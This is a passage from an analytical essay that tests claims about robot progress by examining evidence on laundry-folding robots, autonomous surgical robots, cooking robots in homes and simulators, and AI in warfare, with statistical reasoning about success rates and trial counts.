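A robot that works almost perfectly in its own laboratory can fail most of the time elsewhere. Sunday varied the amount of pre-training data, which people had recorded with sensor gloves, and then gave every version the same extra training on the company's own robots. Without pre-training, the robot succeeded in 96% of attempts under familiar conditions but in only 14% with unfamiliar rooms and objects. With about an eighth of the glove data, success under unfamiliar conditions rose to 90%, and with all of it Memo succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. Success under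 familiar conditions rose only from 96% to 100%, so tests in Sunday's offices alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

In another comparison, Sunday came closer to measuring how errors fall as robot data grows. Memo failed in 24.4% of attempts with an eighth of the data, 12.1% with a quarter, 7.7% with half and 0.9% with all of it. The first doubling halved the failure rate, the second cut it by about a third, and the third by almost nine tenths. A scaling law would need a more regular pattern than that. The last figure is the same 99.1% success rate as in the main test, so it may also include the benefit of extra training aimed at particular failures. (The success rate with an eighth of the data is also lower here than in the first comparison, 76% instead of 90%, and Sunday doesn't explain the difference.)

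The roboticist Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics challenges, told Scientific American that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If so, with data growing exponentially, each new step would take as long as the last. Sunday's results are more encouraging, since its model could learn a new way of folding from a single demonstration and apply it to a garment it hadn't trained on. However, the test covered four folding techniques, all on clothes.

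In autumn 2026, Sunday placed Memo with 20 families from its waiting list. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that over several weeks the robot carried out 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments and had no hardware faults. It worked without remote operation for 99.8% of the working time, according to the same article. This figure is not comparable with July's 99.1%, which is the share of garments that Memo folded successfully, because a badly folded shirt does not change the share of time without teleoperation.

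The autumn figure doesn't show how often Memo needed help, which would matter a great deal to a family that wants to start the robot and go out. If the 1,860 garments took as long to fold as in July, the work lasted about 72 hours, and people helped for 0.2% of that, or just under nine minutes. Interventions averaged less than three minutes each, so there were at least three. Three interventions would affect at most 2.5% of the jobs. If each lasted only 20 seconds, there would have been about 26, perhaps in a fifth of the jobs.

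The success rate is also lower for a whole basket than for a single garment. The average job had about 15 garments, so at July's failure rate, about one job in eight would include at least one failed garment if failures are independent. Such failures are not serious in laundry, but someone would still need to check the machine's work.

Other companies already sell laundry robots. Weave Robotics ships a stationary model, Isaac 0, in California and says its machines have run for more than 2,000 hours. The home robot Neo also attempts laundry, but DeGeurin notes that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset may be controlling it remotely. A video of such a robot folding a towel is evidence of what its arms and hands can do, but not of whether it can work alone.

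### What grew, and for how long

Progress has been fast recently. In 2025, Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* still advised readers not to ask a robot. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot in commercial use that folded the full range of basic clothing, and they rated laundry as "validated in lab", two steps below full commercial use. Within the year, Memo was folding ordinary families' clothes in their bedrooms, and Gobano's robot was working 18-hour shifts.

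No single measure of towel folding improved exponentially from 2010 to 2026. The time per towel may have halved regularly until 2015, but folding speeds then fell far behind that trend. Success rates began at 50 out of 50 and have since depended on how hard the items were to fold. The range of clothes and homes has grown enormously, but dividing Sunday's nine types of garment by the PR2's one doesn't give a rate of progress, because a polo shirt and a pair of leggings don't add equal difficulty. Anyone who wants to apply the towel-folding trend to another task has to choose one of these measures, and the only one that ever looked exponential, time per towel, no longer predicted towel-folding speeds well by 2025.

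## Extrapolating to surgery

Robots were operating on people long before any robot folded a family's laundry, although the popular claim places surgery some years after towel folding. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported in 2016 that robots routinely carried out the crucial steps of some knee replacements, laser eye operations and hair transplants. In all three, the surgical team can hold the target still. Bowels and gallbladders slide, stretch and bleed, which makes operating on them much harder to automate. How predictably the tissue behaves seems to matter more for a robot than how many years a human surgeon has to train.

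### Who controls the robot

"Robotic surgery" usually means remote control. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of procedures with the leading system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, at about 3.15 million in 2025. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes an "exponential rise" in robot-assisted surgery over two decades. Growth in the use of a remote-controlled tool is not evidence of how well a robot operates without a surgeon.

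Researchers grade a surgical robot's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. The definitions in the table follow *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | copies the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | guides or restricts movements that the surgeon controls throughout |
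| 2 | Task autonomy | carries out a specific task, such as a row of stitches, once a person starts it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | plans the work and carries it out after a person chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | High autonomy | makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | performs an entire operation without a person |

Researchers apply the scale differently. Saeidi and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 0, while *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts it at level 1, the lowest level on its scale. That paper rates a bone-milling robot at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, places bone milling at level 4. The levels are also only a ranking, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

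Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models with new capabilities. They rated 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The three most autonomous robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot reached level 3 in the following eight years.

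The approvals since then that attracted most attention have gone to surgeon-controlled machines. Medtronic (2026) announced the first commercial operation in the US with its newly cleared Hugo robot in February. In September, according to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, the agency was planning a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, knew of no clinical study of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. (That presumably leaves out machines that follow a fixed program, such as the bone mills.)

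### STAR and the bowels of eight pigs

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, has the longest record in soft-tissue surgery. A team at Children's National hospital in Washington first presented it in 2016. It joins two ends of a cut bowel with a ring of stitches. People placed fluorescent markers on the tissue, and the robot tracked the markers with an infrared camera, planned its stitches and adjusted the plan as the bowel moved.

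The Children's National paper *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible* reports that all four live pigs survived without complications. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced than those of experienced surgeons and withstood higher pressure before leaking. Its fastest operation on a live pig took 35 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for a surgeon working by hand.

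Strickland reports that people intervened in about 40% of STAR's trials, and Saeidi and colleagues later wrote that only 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment. Blake Hannaford, a pioneer of autonomous surgical robots, called the study a breakthrough but told Strickland that surgeons do much of this work in seconds with staplers.

The 2022 version of STAR worked through small openings in the abdomen, where the bowel moves with each breath. It waited for a pause in the breathing, made two plans and let the operator choose one. After each stitch it took a new image and suggested replanning if the tissue had shifted by more than 3 millimetres. On artificial bowel, it placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. In four live pigs, it placed 66% of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, with a person approving every firing of the needle.

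A surgeon who performed the same operation on a fifth pig got 57% of 21 stitches right at the first attempt and took 25.6 minutes, compared with STAR's average of 62. One comparison animal is too few to establish which is better. In leak tests a week later, two of STAR's joins held at the maximum test pressure of 1.2 pounds per square inch, as the surgeon's did, but the other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. These results are less favorable to STAR than the paper's conclusion that it could match expert surgeons.

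The share of stitches that needed correcting was 42% in 2016, and in 2022 it was 17% on artificial bowel and 34% in live pigs. As a crude estimate, the error rate was halving about every four years if one uses the artificial bowel figure, or about every 18 years if one uses the pig figure. The 2022 operations were keyhole surgery, which is harder than the open surgery of 2016, so the underlying progress was probably faster than either estimate.

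### SRT-H and eight gallbladders

Engineers had programmed STAR with surgeons' techniques. The system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci surgical robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes about 17 hours of recordings on 34 pig gallbladders.

The system has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a problem, it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm further right. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the demonstrators taught this by deliberately putting the robot into bad positions and then showing it how to recover.

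SRT-H completed all 17 clipping and cutting steps on eight gallbladders it had never seen, without anyone correcting its movements. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, so it needed the ability to recover from mistakes. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time. At that rate, if every wrong choice had ruined the operation, the system would have had a 5% chance of getting through 100 choices, or five minutes of work.

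SRT-H did the clipping and cutting, which is one part of removing a gallbladder, so "full operation" overstates the result. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy". People loaded the clips and changed the tools. The organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, although the robot still worked well when the team added red dye to imitate blood. It was also about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

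### Live animals in 2026

Researchers have since used learned policies on living animals. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) shows two runs in which a robot grasped a live pig's bowel and held it taut next to an instrument that a person controlled. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covers a more eye-catching experiment, but a robot's humanoid shape isn't evidence of autonomy, because a surgeon can also control a humanoid remotely.

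Yee and colleagues came closest to a complete procedure. They clipped sensors onto a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix, on four live rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms and an electric cutting tool to operate on four other rabbits. It completed the operation on three of them, taking 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

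However, a person placed the instruments and pressed a key to select which of four phases the policy would carry out next. The key press was needed because the program meant to recognise the phase matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, no better than picking at random. The program failed because the images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, differed from those it was trained on.

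The rabbit experiment is another case where human working time is a poor scale for robots. The operation STAR performed in 2022 took a surgeon 25.6 minutes, while the surgeon's demonstrations on rabbits averaged less than ten seconds. On METR's scale, surgical robots would have got worse, even though Yee and colleagues' policy learned its movements from recordings and needed no markers on the tissue.

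### What eight out of eight proves

Eight successes in eight attempts sound like perfection, but a fairly unreliable robot could produce them by luck. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For SRT-H's eight gallbladders, the bound is 31%. For 50 perfect trials, the number of towels the PR2 folded in 2010, it is 6%. For larger numbers of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. By the same reasoning, a failure rate of 75% can't be ruled out after three successes in four rabbits. All these bounds assume that the next patient resembles the ones in the test.

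Surgeons have to meet a much stricter standard. Injury to the main bile duct is one of the most serious complications of keyhole gallbladder removal, and it typically occurs in a few operations per thousand. To show with the same confidence that a robot's rate is below three per thousand, a team would need about 1,000 consecutive operations without one. A supervising surgeon can often take over before a failed step causes an injury. But US surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even one injury per hundred operations would mean 7,000 injured patients a year.

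The number of steps makes high reliability harder to reach. If each step succeeds independently, the success rates multiply, as in Ord's constant-hazard model.

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 17 steps succeed | Failed operations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42% | 582 |
| 99% | 84% | 157 |
| 99.9% | 98.3% | 17 |
| 99.98% | 99.7% | 3 |

In live pigs, STAR placed 66% of stitches correctly on the first attempt. At that rate, it would complete a ring of 21 stitches without any adjustment about once in 5,600 operations.

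Self-correction helps because only unrepaired mistakes count. A robot that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. SRT-H's record is compatible with that rate but doesn't prove it. Its eight operations contained 136 steps without an unrepaired failure, which supports a success rate of at least 97.8% per step. Over the 17 steps of an operation, that comes to a 69% chance of success. The upper bound on failed operations is again 31%, because counting steps instead of operations adds no new evidence.

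### Reasons to extrapolate

Training data for surgical robots could become plentiful, because a da Vinci can record the surgeon's movements during ordinary operations. If developers could use 1% of 2025's procedures, they would have about 31,500 examples. Public collections are much smaller. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) analyses one release from the Versius robot, with 99 gallbladder removals in people. Yee and colleagues' clip-on sensors could add data from hand-held surgery, which made up about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in US hospitals between 2012 and 2019.

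Some skill also transfers from outside surgery. In Yee and colleagues' simulator, a robot using a standard image-processing network trained on the demonstrations strained against the entry point in 88% of attempts. Using a general-purpose vision model that had not itself been trained on surgery cut this to 6%. A vision model trained on surgical images brought no further benefit. So progress in general computer vision may well speed up the development of surgical robots, as the popular claim assumes.

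The transfer was much weaker between two surgical settings that look almost identical. Training on appendix surgery in dead rabbits improved the policy's predictions for live rabbits when the team had few live recordings, but made practically no difference when it used half or all of them. If training on such a similar task helps so little, the movements a robot learns from folding towels are unlikely to help much in surgery.

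The scope of the demonstrations has also grown. STAR joined bowel stitch by stitch, SRT-H performed 17 different steps, and the rabbit policy went from grasping the appendix to cutting it off. *EndoRSI* (2026), a system that improves its policy over several generations, inserted an endoscope into pig tracheas outside the body in 16 of 21 attempts, compared with two to seven for other autonomous policies. These results show steady progress, but we can't calculate a growth rate from them because each team chose a different operation.

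### Bleeding, rare events and the price of a mistake

The human body varies in ways these experiments mostly avoided. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares surgery to driving, with anatomy as the road, and predicts that anatomy will delay full autonomy for a long time. Organs differ between patients, look like neighbouring organs and change shape when an instrument touches them. A surgical robot could be limited to the simplest cases, as driverless taxis avoid the hardest roads, but a surgeon may not discover unusual anatomy until the operation is under way.

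The most important events are also the rarest in the data. At three bile duct injuries per thousand operations, the 99 Versius recordings have only about a one in four chance of containing even one. Even 31,500 recordings would contain fewer than 100. SRT-H's demonstrators could stage a missed grasp as often as they liked, but developers would have to use animals or simulators to stage a torn artery, and simulators handle soft tissue and liquids badly.

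Mistakes and slowness do far more harm in surgery than in a laundry. One bad cut can injure a patient permanently, and a slow robot keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. Close supervision reduces the danger, but it uses up the surgeon's time that automation was supposed to save. When STAR operated on live pigs, supervision took about ten minutes per operation, and a surgeon could have done the whole operation in 26 minutes.

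### A first demonstration and routine use

In 2016, Peter Kim, a surgeon on the STAR team, said that with the right partner, some or all of the technology could reach the bedside within two years. Six years later, the team was still operating on pigs. In August 2026, the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still described STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of its kind. STAR is therefore still not in routine use in people more than ten years after its first demonstration in a live animal.

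Faster computers can shorten policy development, but patients don't heal any faster. Ethical rules also limit the number of animals, which is why Saeidi and colleagues had a single comparison pig. If AI agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 100-fold during a two-year clinical trial. A robot whose software is frozen for that trial will still be running the old version at the end, and if the company updates the software, it may have to repeat part of the trial.

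How much evidence regulators require will depend on whether autonomy arrives in small steps or one large one. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that level 4 and 5 robots will need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest and slowest route. So far, 90% of the robots they found have reached the market by an easier route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Only 39% came with data from clinical tests. Lee and colleagues worry that a series of small changes could
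 bring complex machines into hospitals by this route without enough proof of safety. It could also bring automatic clipping, supervised by a surgeon, into routine use years before a robot removes a gallbladder alone.

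## Extrapolating to cooking

Restaurant kitchens have already automated single steps, as hospitals may do with clipping. Robots fry and portion food for paying customers, and some companies have built automated kitchens around a fixed menu. The popular claim is about a different machine, a general robot that can make dinner in a home it has never seen.

### One step in a fixed place

Flippy, a robot from Miso Robotics in Los Angeles, fries food in restaurants such as White Castle. In February, Miso Robotics' *Restaurant AI and Robotics Pioneer Miso Unveils Previously Stealth Zippy Product* (2026) reported that Flippy had cooked more than 5 million baskets and operated in seven US states. Miso Robotics (2026) gave the same figures in June, so they don't provide a growth rate.

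Other machines are just as specialised. *Welcome to the future* (Channick, 2026) describes sushi machines at a Chicago trade show in May. They make rice sheets, shape rice balls or cut rolls, and cost $17,000 to $22,500.

Factories divide up the work the most. Perishable News' *Chef Robotics Advances Bi-Manual Physical AI System for Prep Table Food Assembly* (2026) describes production lines on which each ingredient of a meal has its own workstation, so a robot arm only has to put the right amount of one ingredient into a passing tray. Even for this task, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026), robots long made little economic sense for manufacturers with many recipes, each with its own mix of ingredients.

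In each case, someone removed the hardest parts of cooking before the robot started. For example, a timer can replace a cook's judgment when portions are standard and the oil is at a known temperature.

### Kitchens with a fixed menu

An automated kitchen combines several such steps. In 2015, the London company Moley demonstrated a pair of robot arms that repeated a chef's recorded movements. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) reports that a newer machine in Changsha, China, makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, using software to control the heat, timing and seasoning.

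The best-known failure is Zume, a pizza company that started in 2015 and raised over $450 million. It had shut down completely three years before Miso Robotics bought its technology, according to QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026). The shutdown isn't good evidence that its robots couldn't make pizza, since a company can also fail because its machines cost more than the wages they save. Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, thinks Zume may have been too early for the market, though Miso had just bought its patents. Spyce, the robot kitchen of the salad chain Sweetgreen, sold for $186 million, but the sale isn't good evidence of what its machines could do either.

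### General robots at the stove

In May 2026, the startup Genesis AI introduced a robot model that cooks, makes smoothies and plays the piano. Its cooking demonstration lasts about four minutes and includes more than 20 subtasks, such as cutting tomatoes and whisking, according to i-SCOOP's *GENE 26.5 by Genesis AI brings dexterous robots into focus*. Notebookcheck reports that the robot moves at 60 to 70% of human speed and that many steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time. Cracking an egg with one hand succeeds only about half the time.

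If 19 steps succeed at those rates and the egg at 50%, the robot gets through the whole recipe without a failed step in 7 to 19% of attempts, and a video needs only one such attempt. The same caution applies to a video, played at four times real speed, of a humanoid making a burger for the founder of Tau Robotics and then tidying up. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, stresses that the video is a single continuous take, which rules out splicing several attempts together but does not rule out earlier failed takes.

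Long recipes also require a robot to remember what is already in the pan. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave one of Physical Intelligence's policies two kinds of memory in *MEM*. Up to 54 seconds of recent video helps the robot correct a slipped grasp. The model also keeps rewriting a short text that records the finished steps and leaves out details that no longer matter. Robots with both memories cleaned a kitchen and made a grilled cheese sandwich, in tasks lasting up to 15 minutes.

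A later model from the company, π0.7, cooked sweet potato in a fryer after only two training examples with one, according to Turkmenistan Live's *Робот Pi0.7 начал осваивать задачи, которым его не учили* (2026). But it needed step-by-step instructions, and it can't make toast without them.

In Wuhan, a household robot called SeeLight S1 served bread and chicken in under eight minutes. Global Times' *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* reports that it had trained for less than a month in the same model apartment. The kitchen was familiar, and the only cooking was reheating the chicken in a microwave.

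### Success rates on whole tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition in simulated houses, is better evidence of a trend than videos are. A person steering the robot remotely takes about six minutes on average to complete one of the 2026 tasks. A robot fully succeeds at a task only if it meets every goal condition.

The 2025 winner fully completed 12.4% of its attempts at 50 tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 48.2% on 100 tasks, with less time allowed. The team's system, which came second, did slightly better on the new tasks than on the 50 old ones. On the old tasks it succeeded 38.1% of the time in the team's own tests, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. Success on those tasks more than tripled in a year, while failures fell by less than a third. Two annual results can't show whether either rate is changing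 exponentially.

Results from a team's own tests can also be too optimistic. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a 45.4% success rate on the public test set for a system that scored 32.0% on the organisers' private one.

He and colleagues' system attempted each task 30 times. Its results on food vary enormously.

| Simulated task | Full success |
|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 97% |
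| Cook hot dogs | 87% |
| Cook a frozen pie | 73% |
| Cook a brisket | 60% |
| Chop an onion | 47% |
| Halve an egg | 33% |
| Cook bacon | 17% |
| Make pizza | 0% |

A brisket needs hours in a real oven, but most of that time is spent waiting, and the robot succeeded at the brisket task almost twice as often as at halving an egg. The order of difficulty also varies between robots. The policy in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) earned only 7% of the available credit on the brisket.

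Larchenko's team had won in 2025, and its new policy improved on most of the old tasks, but the team's score on the bacon task fell from 76% of the available credit to zero. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the training demonstrations. That probably explains part of the drop, although the policy also failed in the other three kitchens. When the team reviewed ten tasks from both years, failures from doing steps in the wrong order had halved, but failures from clumsy grasping and placing had not declined.

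RoboCasa365, a set of 365 tasks in simulated kitchens, separates single skills from chains of two to 15 subtasks. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies, of which NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 did best. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra plans each movement, previews it and stops if the gripper misses its target.

| System | Single skills | Chains in the training data | New chains |
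|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 (March 2026) | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| RLDX-1, a specialised robot policy | 60.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
| RPent, a language model using RLDX-1 | 87.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% |
| Auriga (November 2026) | 92.2% | 67.5% | 57.5% |

Single-skill success roughly doubled between the first and last rows, while success on chains rose about ninefold. A larger rise for chains is expected when the success rates of the steps are multiplied together, as with the 17 steps of gallbladder surgery. Five skills in a row succeed 1.5% of the time if each succeeds 43% of the time, and 67% of the time if each succeeds 92.2% of the time. Success on long recipes can therefore rise sharply even when progress on individual skills is steady or slowing.

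The comparison makes Auriga look somewhat better than it is. GR00T N1.5 worked in different kitchens, and the simulation paused while Auriga's language model was generating its response. Auriga could also read the program that checks for success and see which conditions it had already met, whereas a cook at a real stove has to judge whether the food is done without such help.

The number of steps doesn't fully determine difficulty either. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that another robot policy scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of attempts but seared meat in only 16%. Auriga failed every time at packing identical lunches and making iced lemonade.

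### An omelette, step by step

An omelette takes a person about five minutes. Some of its steps are easy for machines, while for others there are hardly any measurements.

| Step | What robots have done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Find the eggs, butter and pan | fetched food in simulated kitchens, but failed on bacon with the tray on another shelf | prepared settings |
| Crack the eggs | factory machines do it routinely; Genesis AI's robot hand succeeds about half the time | reliable in special machines |
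| Beat them | Genesis AI's robot whisks by hand; an electric mixer does the same job | reliable in special machines |
| Season | Genesis AI's robot adds salt | prepared settings; adjusting it needs taste |
| Judge the heat | recipe machines control their own burners | needs judgment on an unfamiliar stove |
| Turn or fold the omelette | no published success rate seems to exist | needs judgment of doneness |
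| Serve it | SeeLight S1 served a reheated breakfast | prepared settings |
| Clean up | 90% for scrubbing a board and 54% for loading a dishwasher, both simulated | prepared settings |

A fixed machine has its greatest advantage in judging the heat. If the pan, burner and amount of egg are always the same, engineers can find the right time once and program it. In an unfamiliar home, the pan may be thinner and the burner stronger, so the robot has to monitor the surface of the egg and detect when the butter starts to brown. A camera and a temperature sensor may well be enough for this, without a sense of smell. But the robot would need to learn which readings go with a good omelette, and feedback is slow, as in other open-ended tasks, because somebody has to taste the results.

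The robot must also decide quickly. On 14 tasks that were hard for their own policy, Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot after Astra had practised on similar scenes. Astra earned 64% of the available credit, compared with 11% for the policy. But a typical attempt cost tens of dollars and ran about 17 times slower than real time. The simulation also paused while Astra computed what to do, whereas in a real kitchen, eggs in a hot pan would have burned. Astra also had trouble with pouring and other dynamic movements, which an omelette requires.

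Most cooking mistakes do less harm than surgical ones. A torn omelette is still edible, and a dropped egg is easy to replace. But a kitchen robot could start a fire or serve undercooked chicken, so it needs to be much more reliable on a few steps than on the rest.

Placing "cooking" at a single point on a scale of difficulty requires choosing one of these steps and a particular kitchen. Machines that can already operate a fryer could take many more years to be able to make an omelette in a stranger's home.

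### Narrower tasks and broader robots

So far, companies have automated cooking mainly by making the task narrower. As with remote-controlled surgical robots, growing sales of fryer robots and portioning arms don't indicate when a general robot will do the work alone.

The simulated results do show robots handling a wider range of tasks. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that once a model begins to combine skills, its abilities grow faster than its training data. Doubling the number of skills from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible five-skill sequences from 100,000 to 3.2 million. But most of those sequences aren't useful recipes, and a robot can use the rest only if it performs each skill reliably enough to finish the sequence. The system built by He and colleagues could often do the task, but not consistently. It would have succeeded in 79.5% of cases if the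 team could have picked its best run for each one, almost twice its normal rate.

I find the evidence for robots with broader skills convincing in simulation but weak in real kitchens. Laundry robots have been graded on hundreds of attempts in unfamiliar homes, while the evidence for cooking robots is mostly videos. A comparable test would have a robot cook whole dishes in unfamiliar homes and count every failure.

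The two approaches are also starting to converge. Chef Robotics is developing a two-armed robot that would assemble a complete burger or burrito at a preparation table, which the company considers harder than its conveyor work because one robot must do every step. It also says that ordinary robot models can't handle food well enough because most learn from rigid objects. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative, but the clumsy grasping in Larchenko and colleagues' tests is consistent with it.

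Homes may get automated cooking without a general-purpose robot. Dishwashers spray hot water inside a closed box after the owner loads the plates, instead of copying how a person washes up at a sink. A countertop machine that makes omelettes from eggs a person has cracked would be a similar compromise, and trends in robot dexterity would not predict when it goes on sale.

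## Extrapolating to warfare

In warfare, unlike in cooking or towel folding, an opponent is trying to make the machine fail. Kurzweil based his forecast that intelligent machines would become crucial to military success on Moore's law, a trend that no opponent was trying to stop. Warfare also involves many tasks. A weapon has to reach an area, find a target, recognise it and steer into it, while someone coordinates it with others, plans the attack and judges whether it is lawful and wise.

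As with surgical robots, a person may still be controlling an uncrewed machine. US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Software had taken over individual functions, but people still decided what to attack.

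### Dogfights before muddy fields

Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the US Air Force Test Pilot School, calls close-range air combat one of the most difficult skills a military pilot must master. It was also one of the first that machines learned. Eight companies invited by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent less than a year training AI agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning agent, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

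The simulation left out much of the difficulty. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the agents had perfect information about the state of the fight, while the human pilot did not. The agents also hadn't learned the safety rules that keep a pilot from breaking a real jet. Five straight wins are also a small sample. By the formula used for surgical robots' perfect records, they are compatible with losing up to 45% of fights.

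DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it spent two weeks in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, at up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet of the other jet. Defense News (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights in total and that the two pilots on board never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often it won. Because the public record includes a perfect score in simulation but no win rate for real flights, there is no trend to extrapolate. The record does show that the skill carried over from a simulator to a real jet in a little over two years.

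Driving across a battlefield has proved harder than flying over it, and robots there lack the mapped roads that driverless taxis use. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and President Zelenskyy announced in April that drones and robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. But The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that unmanned robots aren't necessarily autonomous, since people steered the ones in a similar 2024 operation by remote control. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, finds that ground robots struggle in mud, jungle and towns but do much better at carrying supplies and wounded soldiers.

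### Finding a target

CSIS reports that drones' target-recognition software used to work at about 300 metres and now works at about one kilometre in combat, or two in ideal conditions. That is between 1.7 and 2.7 doublings, but without dates we can't calculate a doubling time. Greater range also doesn't mean that the software makes fewer mistakes.

Mistakes are hard to predict from a fixed test because they depend on what else is in the area. Suppose software classifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian vehicles correctly. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of the vehicles it flags as military are military. In an area with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, it flags 99 of each, so half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Israeli military detected hundreds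 of thousands of targets with AI between October 2023 and the end of 2025, but a count of targets found does not indicate accuracy.

The most autonomous weapon in wide use may be the Hornet, a US-developed attack drone that Ukraine sends against Russian supply lines. Analysts in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, say operators launch it towards a rough area, where it identifies and tracks targets on its own. If it also attacks them without a person's approval, it meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, calls its guidance semi-autonomous. RSIS also cites analysts' assessment that drones of this class made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. We can't calculate a success rate from that figure without knowing how many drones were launched and how many wrong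 vehicles were hit.

### The last stretch

Small attack drones usually fly by remote control, with a pilot watching live video through goggles. Near the ground the radio link often fails, because hills and buildings block it or the enemy jams it. With machine guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it even if the connection drops.

The standard figure is CSIS's estimate that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is based on interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers, and not on a controlled comparison. A hit can mean reaching a reasonable radius around the target. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. For highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30–50% of the time, the gain would be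 at most 2.7 times.

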